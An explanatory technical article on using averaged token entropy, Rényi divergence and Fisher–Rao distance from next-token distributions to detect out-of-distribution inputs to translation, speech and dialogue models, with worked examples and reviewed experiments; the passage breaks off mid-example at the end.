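# Average token-level uncertainty as an out-of-distribution score for generated text

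## How the score is computed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data, such as a Catalan sentence given to a Spanish-to-English translation model. Catalan is close enough to Spanish that the model will usually produce some output. One way to catch such inputs is to measure the spread of the model's probabilities at each token it writes, average that measure over the sentence, and issue a warning when the average is unusual.

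*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) gives sample outputs from an open-source Spanish-to-English model run on Catalan sentences. The model left "Bon any nou!" (Happy New Year!) unchanged, turned "Moltes felicitats!" (Congratulations!) into "Moltes congrats!", and produced a long run of the letter a for "Açò és un peix" (This is a fish). These failures are obvious, but the model also translated a proverb meaning that liars will end up stealing as "The one who's mindless, he'll steal". That translation is fluent but wrong, and a reader who doesn't know Catalan has no reason to distrust it.

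The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes the input, but the score uses no feature of the Catalan sentence itself, only the sentence that the model generates in response. The quality of that output does not determine the label. Darrin and colleagues also show the OOD input "Austràlia no és Àustria" translated almost correctly as "Austràlia is not Austria". A Spanish sentence is still in-distribution even if the model translates it badly.

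Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors need the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its outputs, but companies that offer a model through a programming interface do not provide them. Operators also cannot collect examples of every odd input that users may send. Darrin and colleagues therefore required their detector to need no OOD examples, use only the model's output probabilities, work on top of any existing model, and raise average output quality by removing what it flags.

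### Next-token distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the next-token distribution, which assigns every token a probability based on the input and the tokens written so far. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of each token's probability at the step where it was written. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) bases its treatment of translation and speech recognition on this factorisation.

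A decoding method then chooses each token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so improbable tokens occasionally appear. Several common methods fall between these two. Top-K sampling, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) defines it, keeps the K most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. It is the same as greedy decoding when K is 1 and the same as plain sampling when K is the vocabulary size. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens that together hold most of the probability, because it found the long tail of the distribution unreliable for writing open-ended text.

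Another setting is the temperature, T. The software divides all logits by T before applying the softmax. Values below 1 make the distribution more peaked, and values above 1 flatten it.

### Four measures of one step

Let p be a next-token distribution over a vocabulary of n tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Token entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where a token with probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all tokens are equally probable. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that maximum is about 10.8 nats.

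Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token it produced. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token sampled from the same distribution. Negating the mean surprisal of a sentence gives its length-normalised log-likelihood, a common baseline in this literature.

Maximum probability is the largest of the n probabilities. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

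The fourth measure compares p with a reference distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and here the reference is the uniform distribution u, which gives every token the probability 1/n. Writing out the definition gives

KL(p‖u) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/n)) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + log n = log n − H(p).

The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Divergence from uniform is therefore high when the distribution is peaked and zero when it is flat, and it contains no information that entropy lacks. The same result follows from a more general identity, which *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses in work on recognising machine-written text: cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence at every position, and averaging over positions preserves the equality. The cross-entropy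 between any p and the uniform distribution is always log n. Since the vocabulary stays the same throughout a sentence,

average divergence from uniform = log n − average token entropy.

Sorting a pile of sentences by one quantity gives exactly the reverse of sorting them by the other. This holds for KL divergence taken in the direction shown. Swapping p and u gives a different quantity, which is infinite as soon as a single token has probability zero. (The RAINPROOF detector uses two relatives of KL divergence, the Rényi divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance.)

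### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and a sentence generated in three steps. At the first step, the model assigns most of the probability to one token. At the second, it splits the probability evenly among all four tokens, and at the third, evenly between two. Entropies and divergences are in nats.

| Step | Next-token distribution | Maximum probability | Token entropy | Divergence from uniform |
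|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.168 | 1.219 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean | | 0.573 | 0.749 | 0.637 |

In every row entropy and divergence add up to log 4, which is 1.386, and so do the two means.

The table omits surprisal because it depends on which token the model generates. If the first step produces the most likely token, the surprisal is 0.03. If the model instead samples one of the tokens with probability 0.01, the surprisal is 4.6. The entropy of the step is 0.168 in both cases because it depends only on the distribution. If the two later distributions stay the same, drawing the unlikely token raises the sentence's mean surprisal from 0.70 to 2.23 and leaves its average entropy unchanged. In a real model, the unlikely token becomes part of the context and may well change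 the later distributions, so it can still affect entropy at later steps. Greedy decoding prevents such a draw because it always takes the most likely token, whose surprisal never exceeds the entropy of its step.

Malinin and Gales describe a trade-off between averaging entropy and averaging surprisal. Both averages estimate the uncertainty over all sentences the model could have written, and they converge with enough sampled sentences. With only a few, entropy gives the steadier estimate because it uses the whole distribution at each step, but surprisal is more sensitive to the particular sentences at hand.

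Decoder settings also affect the score in this example. At temperature 2, the first distribution flattens to roughly (0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08) and its entropy rises from 0.168 to 0.800, while the uniform distribution stays uniform at any temperature. Truncation can lower the score. Nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 95% would keep only the most likely token at the first step, reducing the entropy to zero. Scores are comparable only if they are computed at the same temperature and, if truncation is used, from the distribution before truncation.

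### From steps to a sentence

The complete procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the input, let it generate a sentence, and store the next-token distribution of every step.
2. Compute one number per step, either token entropy or divergence from uniform.
3. Average these numbers over all steps of the sentence.
4. Compare the average with a threshold that the operator has fixed beforehand, and flag the input if it falls on the abnormal side.

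*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, computes mean token entropy this way, applying softmax to the logits and averaging the token entropies in nats. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes token entropy as the simplest uncertainty estimate, one that needs a single generation and no comparison between alternative answers. It is also quick to compute. Darrin and colleagues report about two milliseconds for their averaged divergence. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input's internal representation lies from those of stored examples, took about as long per use but also needed 40 seconds of preparation.

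Dividing by the number of steps is necessary because a sum would grow with length. Malinin and Gales point out that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so without the division a detector would partly measure the translation's length. The average also depends on which steps are included. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*, a published implementation, the sentence-level mean covers every step, while the version that lists entropies token by token drops the last one. This difference can matter for a three-word answer but hardly matters for a long paragraph.

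Darrin and colleagues also tried condensing the steps by taking the minimum, maximum or standard deviation along the sentence. The standard deviation did fairly well, but none of these beat the plain mean. They also tried averaging the distributions first and then scoring the result, which failed to separate OOD inputs from normal ones at all. In the toy example, the averaged distribution is about (0.57, 0.25, 0.09, 0.09), with an entropy of 1.09 nats, while the mean entropy is 0.749. If a model gives all the probability to one token at every step, but to a different token each time, the mean entropy is zero even though the averaged distribution is spread across many tokens. Darrin and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty at each step is what matters and that averaging the distributions destroys it.

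Darrin and colleagues call their setting "black-box" because it does not use hidden states, but it still requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. LM-Polygraph classes the same kind of score as usable only with "whitebox" models, which users run with access to the model's computations. Closed commercial models do not always expose the full distribution, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, and *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) averages an entropy estimate built from those alone.

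The error in such an estimate depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose an interface returned only the top two probabilities at each step of the toy example, and the operator added up their entropy terms. The first step would get 0.076 instead of 0.168, the second would get 0.693 instead of 1.386, and the third would keep its correct value of 0.693. The second step, with four equally probable tokens, would then get the same estimate as the third, which has only two.

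### Where the approach comes from

Using output probabilities to detect OOD inputs comes from work on classifiers, which produce one distribution per input instead of one per token. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class, and treated a low value as a sign of an error or an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as a baseline that was still hard to beat. Text generation amounts to a long series of classifications, and Darrin and colleagues estimate that it involves two orders of magnitude more classes than usual. They adapted the score to text by averaging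 the maximum probability over the sentence. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried KL divergence from uniform on classifiers and found that its detection results correlated closely with those of maximum probability.

One of their experiments shows why the score needs a threshold from data. They trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and fed it random noise. The predicted class had an average probability of 91%, which, if read as confidence, would suggest that the classifier had recognised a digit. But in nine out of ten random pairs of a digit and a noise image, the digit had the higher maximum probability. The maximum probability can therefore rank inputs well even when it is useless as a measure of confidence.

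The same paper gives an early example of applying the score to whole sequences, using a speech recogniser that outputs phones (the individual sounds of speech). The score detected recordings with added airport, restaurant or train noise almost perfectly, and Chinese speech somewhat less well. But this worked only after Hendrycks and Gimpel removed a "blank" symbol, which the recogniser predicted with great confidence at most time steps for both normal and abnormal recordings.

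### Setting the threshold

The raw value means little by itself, so the operator has to learn what is normal for a given model, usually from a set of in-distribution inputs. Darrin and colleagues score such a set and place the threshold so that at least 80% of it passes. They don't tune the threshold on OOD examples because nobody can gather all the kinds that might turn up. They accept rejecting up to a fifth of the normal data because, they argue, even carefully built datasets may contain a good share of outliers. They also repeated part of their evaluation with a threshold that lets 99% pass.

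Suppose an operator scores ten Spanish sentences by average token entropy and gets 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. Researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy is abnormal, but suppose here that high entropy is. If the operator flags scores above 0.8, eight sentences pass and the two highest are flagged. The operator set this threshold without using any Catalan, so they don't know how much Catalan it will catch.

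### Judging the detector

Researchers who compare detectors use OOD examples, but only for evaluation. Accuracy is misleading when OOD inputs are rare, because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. It is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation.

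Suppose we add twenty Catalan sentences to the ten Spanish ones. One scores 0.35, another 0.65, and the other eighteen more than 1.5. Pairing each Catalan sentence with each Spanish one gives 200 pairs. The Catalan sentence at 0.35 scores higher than three Spanish ones, the one at 0.65 higher than six, and each of the other eighteen higher than all ten. So 189 of the 200 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.945.

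A second measure, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), is the share of Spanish sentences wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the Catalan ones. Catching 95% of the Catalan, or nineteen of the twenty sentences, requires a threshold just below 0.65. Four of the ten Spanish sentences score above that, so the false positive rate is 40%. The same detector's AUROC looks excellent because most pairs of Spanish and Catalan sentences are easy to rank, while its false positive rate looks poor because it depends on the few Catalan sentences that resemble Spanish ones. Real results can show the same pattern. On Spanish and Catalan, the Rényi version of the score in RAINPROOF reached an AUROC of 0.91 with a false positive rate of 0.41.

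An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed. If the operator in the example flagged low entropy instead of high, the AUROC would be 0.055, one minus the earlier value.

Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which an operator has to consider. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report precision-based figures. With the threshold at 0.8, the toy detector catches 90% of the Catalan inputs and wrongly flags 20% of the Spanish ones. If one input in a hundred is Catalan, a thousand inputs produce nine correct warnings and 198 false ones.

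## What the average measures: ensemble experiments on translation and speech

A high average token entropy has at least two causes. The input may allow several good outputs, as when a sentence has many fair translations (data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty), or the model's training may not have covered inputs of that kind (knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty). An OOD detector needs to find knowledge uncertainty, but a single next-token distribution doesn't show which kind is present. Malinin and Gales separated the two by comparing several models trained for the same task. In their experiments, the average token entropy worked very well as a detector on most unfamiliar speech but unevenly on unfamiliar text, and it was usually lower for text in the wrong language than for familiar text.

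### The entropy of a whole output

Token entropy describes one step, while a user cares about the whole output. The chain rule of entropy connects them. Because a sentence's probability is a product over its tokens, the surprisal of a sentence y₁ … y_L is a sum:

−log P(y₁ … y_L) = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}).

Now average both sides over outputs sampled from the model at temperature 1. The left side becomes the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over complete sentences. On the right side, take one step and hold the earlier tokens fixed. The expected surprisal of the next token is then the token entropy of that step, so

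H(output) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L],

where H₁ to H_L are the token entropies along a sampled output and E is the average over all such outputs.

Suppose a model answers a question with either "no" (probability 0.6) or "perhaps" (probability 0.4) followed by one of four equally probable words. This example ignores the end-of-sentence token. The first step has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The second step, which happens only after "perhaps", has an entropy of 1.386 nats. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole output is 0.673 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 1.228 nats. Computing it directly from the five possible outputs, one with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.1 each, gives the same number.

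An operator who samples one output gets a sum of 0.673 in 60% of cases and 2.059 in the other 40%. Neither value equals the entropy of the output, but their expected value, 1.228, does, so one sampled path gives an unbiased estimate. Greedy decoding always writes "no" and gives 0.673, which understates the entropy. If the four continuations followed "no" instead, greedy decoding would overstate it. Sampling at a low temperature or from a truncated distribution also biases the estimate, because it changes how often the model takes each path.

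Dividing by length changes the quantity again. The one-token output has an average entropy of 0.673 and the two-token outputs have 1.030, so the expected average is 0.816. Dividing the total entropy by the expected length of 1.4 tokens gives 0.877. These values differ because the expected average gives a short output the same weight as a long one.

Malinin and Gales decoded with beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at every step and extends the most probable ones. They treated the finished sentences as a sample from the high-probability region and weighted each by its probability. When they used only the best sentence, their entropy measure was the single-path average described in the previous section, but computed from several models.

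### Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data that differ, for example, in their random starting values. Where the training data settle the answer, the models should give similar distributions. Where the data leave it open, each model's distribution depends partly on chance, and the models should differ. At a given step with M models,

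- total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged distribution, H((p₁ + … + p_M) / M);
- expected data uncertainty is the average of the entropies, (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M;
- knowledge uncertainty is the first minus the second.

The difference is the mutual information between the next token and the choice of model. It is zero when all models give the same distribution.

Take two models and a vocabulary of two tokens:

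| The two models | Averaged distribution | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, each model strongly favours a different token. In the second row, both models give the tokens equal probability, as they might with two synonyms. The averaged distribution is the same in both rows, so we can't distinguish the two situations from its entropy, or from the entropy of any other single predictive distribution.

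A detector that runs only one model is at an even greater disadvantage. It would measure an entropy of 0.325 in the first situation and 0.693 in the second, so the input on which the models disagree would appear safer. One model's entropy is just one of the terms that make up expected data uncertainty, and it does not measure disagreement. The term "data uncertainty" is itself reliable only where the models have learned the task. On an unfamiliar input, the spread of each model's distribution may not reflect any real choice between acceptable outputs.

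Malinin and Gales also introduced reverse mutual information, the mean KL divergence from the averaged distribution to each model's distribution. It is 0.511 in the first row of the table and 0 in the second. It is more practical to estimate for whole sentences because it can use the sentences the ensemble already generates, whereas an exact estimate of ordinary mutual information requires sampling from every model separately.

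### The experiments

For translation, Malinin and Gales trained ten large Transformer models from English to German on 4.5 million sentence pairs, and ten more from English to French on 40.8 million. Both datasets came from WMT, a series of public translation competitions. The in-distribution test set was newstest14, about 3,000 English news sentences. For speech recognition, they trained six models on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of people reading books aloud. They combined each ensemble by averaging the models' token probabilities at every step.

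The OOD sets for speech were a noisier and harder part of LibriSpeech, recordings of English-language meetings (the AMI corpus), and French speech. The OOD sets for translation were transcripts of the LibriSpeech recordings, news sentences with their tokens in random order, and the French and German versions of the news sentences. The French and German versions were in the wrong language for the model, which translates from English.

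The table gives AUROC, computed from the single best output, for the speech models and the English–German translation models. Average entropy and mean surprisal measure total uncertainty, and the scores in the two right-hand columns measure knowledge uncertainty.

| OOD input | Average entropy | Mean surprisal | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: noisier readings | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.766 |
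| Speech: meetings | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Speech: French | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Text: speech transcripts | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| Text: shuffled English | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Text: French | 0.264 | 0.185 | 0.630 | 0.721 |
| Text: German | 0.398 | 0.287 | 0.744 | 0.801 |

For speech, average entropy detects unfamiliar recordings about as well as the measures of disagreement do, and detection gets easier as the recordings differ more from the training data. The models' word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, was 4.2% on clean readings and 50.4% on the meetings, so the meetings were far outside what the models could handle. Malinin and Gales say average entropy does well here because a recording has one correct transcription, which leaves little data uncertainty to obscure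 the signal, and because it also carries information about the speaker, the language and the background noise.

A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so normal inputs also produce spread-out distributions. This would explain why the measures of disagreement raise AUROC from 0.82 to about 0.96 on shuffled English. None of the measures does well on speech transcripts, which are still ordinary English.

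The ranking changes when the aim is to find bad outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales sorted in-distribution translations by uncertainty, replaced them with human translations starting from the most uncertain, and measured how fast quality rose. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, mean surprisal scored 0.458 for English–German, average entropy 0.281 and mutual information 0.273. They argue that surprisal does better because it ignores the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write. The gap was much smaller for clean speech, at 0.659 against 0.612. They tested the detection of individual wrong tokens only on speech, because a correct translation can differ from the reference in wording or order. Surprisal was slightly better than entropy at this too.

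Training and running ten models takes far more compute than training and running one. Malinin and Gales tried an ensemble that takes less compute to train, made of the last ten saved versions from a single training run. With five candidate translations per input, the score of the best disagreement measure fell from 0.892 to 0.823 on German input, but only from 0.965 to 0.947 on shuffled English.

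### Input in the wrong language

With the English–German models, French inputs produced lower average entropy than English ones in about 74% of random pairs. Malinin and Gales inspected the outputs and found that the models often copied the input tokens with high probability. A model that is copying has little uncertainty about the next token, so the average entropy is low. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore rate these useless translations as less anomalous than most normal sentences.

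Average entropy was a worse out-of-distribution score when the input language was new to the models. The English–French models had seen French as a target language but had no training in German. For these models, average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.552 on French input and 0.124 on German. For the English–German models, it also did worse on the language that was new to them, French.

Disagreement between models worked better, but not always. For the English–French models, reverse mutual information reached 0.889 on French input but only 0.404 on German. The sentence-level version rose to 0.678 on German with five candidate translations. Models that all copy the source agree with each other, and Malinin and Gales suspect that copying on German was strong enough to affect even the measures of knowledge uncertainty.

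They then used teacher forcing, in which the experimenter supplies the output text and records the model's next-token distribution at each position. When the source was German sentences and the supplied output was their English translations, the English–German models' average entropy separated these inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.983. When the same German sentences were used as both source and output, AUROC fell to 0.224. The source text was the same in both tests, so the drop from nearly perfect to worse than chance came from the change in output text.

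Malinin and Gales conclude that detecting unfamiliar text would be as easy as detecting unfamiliar speech if copying could be eliminated, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. An English–German model never learned to write English, so the English text supplied as its output is abnormal and would probably raise the entropy whatever the source was. A model prevented from copying might write fluent German, and the experiment doesn't measure the entropy in that case.

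### What length normalisation gains and loses

The speech results show how much a detector can gain from dividing by length. The meeting recordings average 7 words per utterance and the clean LibriSpeech test recordings 20, so a sum of entropies tends to make the meetings look normal. Malinin and Gales computed both versions, using all the sentences that beam search returned:

| OOD input | AUROC, summed entropy | AUROC, average entropy |
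|---|---|---|
| Speech: meetings | 0.852 | 0.965 |
| Text: speech transcripts | 0.521 | 0.660 |
| Text: shuffled English | 0.656 | 0.829 |
| Text: French | 0.637 | 0.271 |
| Text: German | 0.449 | 0.408 |

An average dilutes a short burst of uncertainty. One token with an entropy of 3 nats adds 0.6 to the average of a five-token output but only 0.06 to that of a fifty-token output. Malinin and Gales think this explains the French result, because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that the model fails to copy, and a sum keeps that token's full uncertainty in the score.

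Length alone may explain part of this. The French news sentences average 32.1 words and the English ones 27.0, so a sum would tend to be higher for French even if the entropy per token were the same. The German sentences average 28.2 words, close to the English, and the sum helped very little for them.

Long outputs have a further disadvantage because the average gives much of its weight to later tokens, whose uncertainty carries less information about whether the input was unusual. Malinin and Gales note that uncertainty at the first tokens depends more on the input, while uncertainty at later tokens depends more on the text already written.

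Some systems correct only partly for length. The beam score, a common way to rank candidate translations, divides the log-probability by ((5 + L) / 6)^0.6, where L is the length in tokens. Increasing L from 10 to 40 multiplies this divisor by about 1.9, compared with 4 when dividing by L itself.

### Dutch input to a German–English model

In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) trained a model to translate German into English on 4.6 million sentence pairs, then tested it on 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares many words with German, so it looks like plausible German to someone who speaks neither language.

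Xiao and colleagues trained one model and varied it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They ran the model ten times with different parts switched off, which gave them ten slightly different models, and measured how much the ten translations differed. They compared the translations using BLEU, a standard score for the overlap of words and phrases between two texts. For every pair of translations, they subtracted the BLEU score from 1 and squared the result, then averaged over the pairs.

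Dutch input produced much more disagreement than German. On a scale where 10,000 means no overlap, the average for Dutch ranged from about 4,800 for the shortest outputs to 7,000 for the longest. For German, the highest average in any length group was about 2,800. Histograms of the scores show two clearly separated groups. The beam score, which uses only the probability of one output, did worse than the dropout measures at picking out reliable translations from the mixture of German and Dutch. On normal English–German input, the beam score was good enough and did slightly better than the dropout measures. The dropout measures had an advantage when training data were scarce or the input was unfamiliar.

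Disagreement worked here because the model produced varying fragments instead of copying its input. For one Dutch sentence about debtor countries, the sample outputs differed in every run and included strings such as "bankrbankrbankr" and repeated phrases about control and business.

Malinin and Gales tried the same BLEU-based measure on their own ensembles and got AUROCs of 0.468 for French and 0.361 for German input to the English–German models. Copying would account for these low scores, since the outputs of models that all reproduce the source overlap perfectly. The two studies differ in languages, translation direction and training data, so they don't show which of these factors determines whether a model copies or breaks down.

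### Whether token entropy matches real variability

Even on familiar inputs, average entropy measures data uncertainty only if the spread of the model's distributions matches the variety of real text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed testing this by comparing the model's log loss, which is the mean surprisal it assigns to text written by people, with its entropy per token when it generates its own text. For an accurate model, the two should be nearly equal.

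The model's log loss on human text and the entropy of its own text differed for every model in the comparison. Braverman and colleagues reported both values as exponentials, which are roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own text, or 3.17 and 4.11 nats per token. Log loss is never lower than the true entropy of the text, so a model whose entropy exceeds its log loss overestimates how varied human writing is.

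Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and let it continue, limiting each sample to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly, while entropy on the models' own continuations kept rising. Large models drifted about as fast as small ones on Wikipedia articles and stories, but less on code.

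Their explanation starts with the fact that human language contains many rare tokens, so a model has to give each some probability even if it saw the token only once in training. Eventually the model samples one, the token becomes part of the context, and the following distributions flatten because the context is now unfamiliar. More training data helps slowly because it also brings in new rare tokens. Under the scaling their theory predicts for one of the prose datasets, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

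An excess of entropy that grows with length is harder to correct than a constant one, which wouldn't harm a detector because the operator sets the threshold on outputs from the same model. If two inputs are equally familiar, the one with the longer output would get the higher average. Dividing by length doesn't remove this bias, because the entropy per token is itself rising. The problem should be smaller for a translated sentence of 25 words than for a 1,000-token story, and greedy decoding avoids drawing the rare tokens that start the drift.

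Cao and colleagues also tested models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, and in the largest models entropy ended up below log loss. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect. An operator therefore can't reuse a base model's threshold for its instruction-tuned version. Calibration in this sense is also an average over many prompts, so a model could be calibrated overall and still have far too much entropy on some inputs and far too little on others.

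### Ambiguous questions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of where uncertainty in language models comes from, reports that uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models answered wrongly. If average entropy measured data uncertainty, it should be high for ambiguous questions, because they can be understood in several ways. But models often settle on one reading and answer it as if no other existed, so scores based on token probabilities come out low. Scores based on agreement between repeated answers also come out low, because the model can choose the same reading every time.

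*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the sport. A model that assumes the question is about one particular league may produce the winner's name with almost no token entropy, even though the question is ambiguous. The paper argues that answers can be a redundant or even misleading sign of ambiguity, and it proposes estimating this kind of uncertainty from the possible readings of the question, before the model generates any answer.

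Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite error. A request to name a French river is clear, but the model has many good first tokens. *Why Don't You Know?* found that such questions raise the scores of correct answers, so that they overlap more with the scores of wrong answers. An operator who flags high scores will stop some correct answers to clear questions and let through confident answers to vague ones.

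*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that labels marking ambiguous questions made it easier to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty. The experiments covered English questions and measures that compare the meanings of answers, such as semantic entropy, so the benefit for token averages remains to be tested. The method also needs training examples with ambiguity labels, which many applications don't have.

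## RAINPROOF: average divergence from uniform in translation and dialogue

RAINPROOF scores a generated sentence by the average divergence of its next-token distributions from the uniform distribution. It works with one existing model, whereas the ensembles of Malinin and Gales can separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty but require training and running several models. Darrin and colleagues released the method in 2022 and presented it at the natural language processing conference EMNLP in December 2023. In their tests, it detected unfamiliar languages much better than likelihood did. But it performed close to chance on two large multilingual models, and filtering by likelihood left slightly better translations on average.

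A second version of the detector compares each output with a reference set of stored outputs from normal inputs. Darrin and colleagues added it because the uniform distribution is an arbitrary standard of what is normal.

### Rényi divergence and unlikely tokens

Rényi divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q, and it has an adjustable order, α:

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α).

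As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. When q is the uniform distribution u over n tokens, the formula simplifies to

D_α(p‖u) = log n − H_α(p), where H_α(p) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ pᵢ^α

is the Rényi entropy of p. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) states this identity for every order from zero to infinity. Ranking sentences by their average Rényi divergence from uniform therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by average Rényi entropy. It doesn't give the exact reverse of ranking them by average token entropy, except when α is 1.

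The order determines how much the unlikely tokens affect the divergence. Orders above 1 emphasise the likely tokens, and orders below 1 make the divergence sensitive to the tail, as *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) explains. For example, two distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might both give the top token a probability of 0.99. One splits the remaining 1% evenly among ten other tokens, and the other splits it evenly among all 49,999. The table gives their divergence from uniform in nats.

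| α | 1% split among 10 tokens | 1% split among 49,999 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.80 | 10.80 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 (KL) | 10.74 | 10.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 10.28 | 4.52 | 5.76 |
| 0 | 8.42 | 0 | 8.42 |

Maximum probability is the same for these two distributions, and KL divergence is nearly the same. At α = 0.5 their scores are far apart, because taking the square root makes each tiny probability much larger, and there are 49,999 tiny probabilities.

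Temperature has a similar effect. Dividing the logits by 2 is the same as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results. If α is 0.5, the score then depends partly on the sum of the fourth roots of the original probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.0001 has a fourth root of 0.1, so it adds a tenth as much to that sum as a token with a probability close to 1.

Darrin and colleagues found the highest AUROC at temperatures above 2 and low values of α, and they recommend α = 0.5 with a temperature of 2. These settings worked consistently across shifts, while the best temperature for maximum probability varied by dataset. However, Darrin and colleagues compared the settings on their benchmark's own OOD inputs, so results may be somewhat worse on a new kind of input.

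For the reference-set version, values of α near 0 worked best in dialogue. Darrin and colleagues take this as evidence that the tail contains information about the text being processed. Setting α to exactly 0 would be useless for comparison with the uniform distribution, because softmax gives every token a positive probability and the divergence is then always zero, as in the last row of the table. For small positive α, D_α(p‖u) is approximately α times KL(u‖p), which weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely it is.

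The score relies on the tail of the token distribution, so an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens hinders it even more than it hinders average entropy.

### Fisher–Rao distance

The other measure in RAINPROOF is the Fisher–Rao distance,

FR(p, q) = (2/π) · arccos Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

If we take the square root of every probability in a distribution, the squares of the results sum to 1, so the distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Fisher–Rao distance is proportional to the length of the shortest arc between two such points, as *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) explains. With the factor 2/π, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Unlike Rényi divergence in general, it is the same in both directions.

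At α = 0.5, the Rényi divergence is −2 log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which contains the same sum as the other measure. The two measures always rank single steps in the same order by distance from uniform, but they can rank whole sentences differently. Suppose both steps of sentence A have the distribution from the example with 49,999 alternatives, while sentence B has one step with ten alternatives and one that is exactly uniform.

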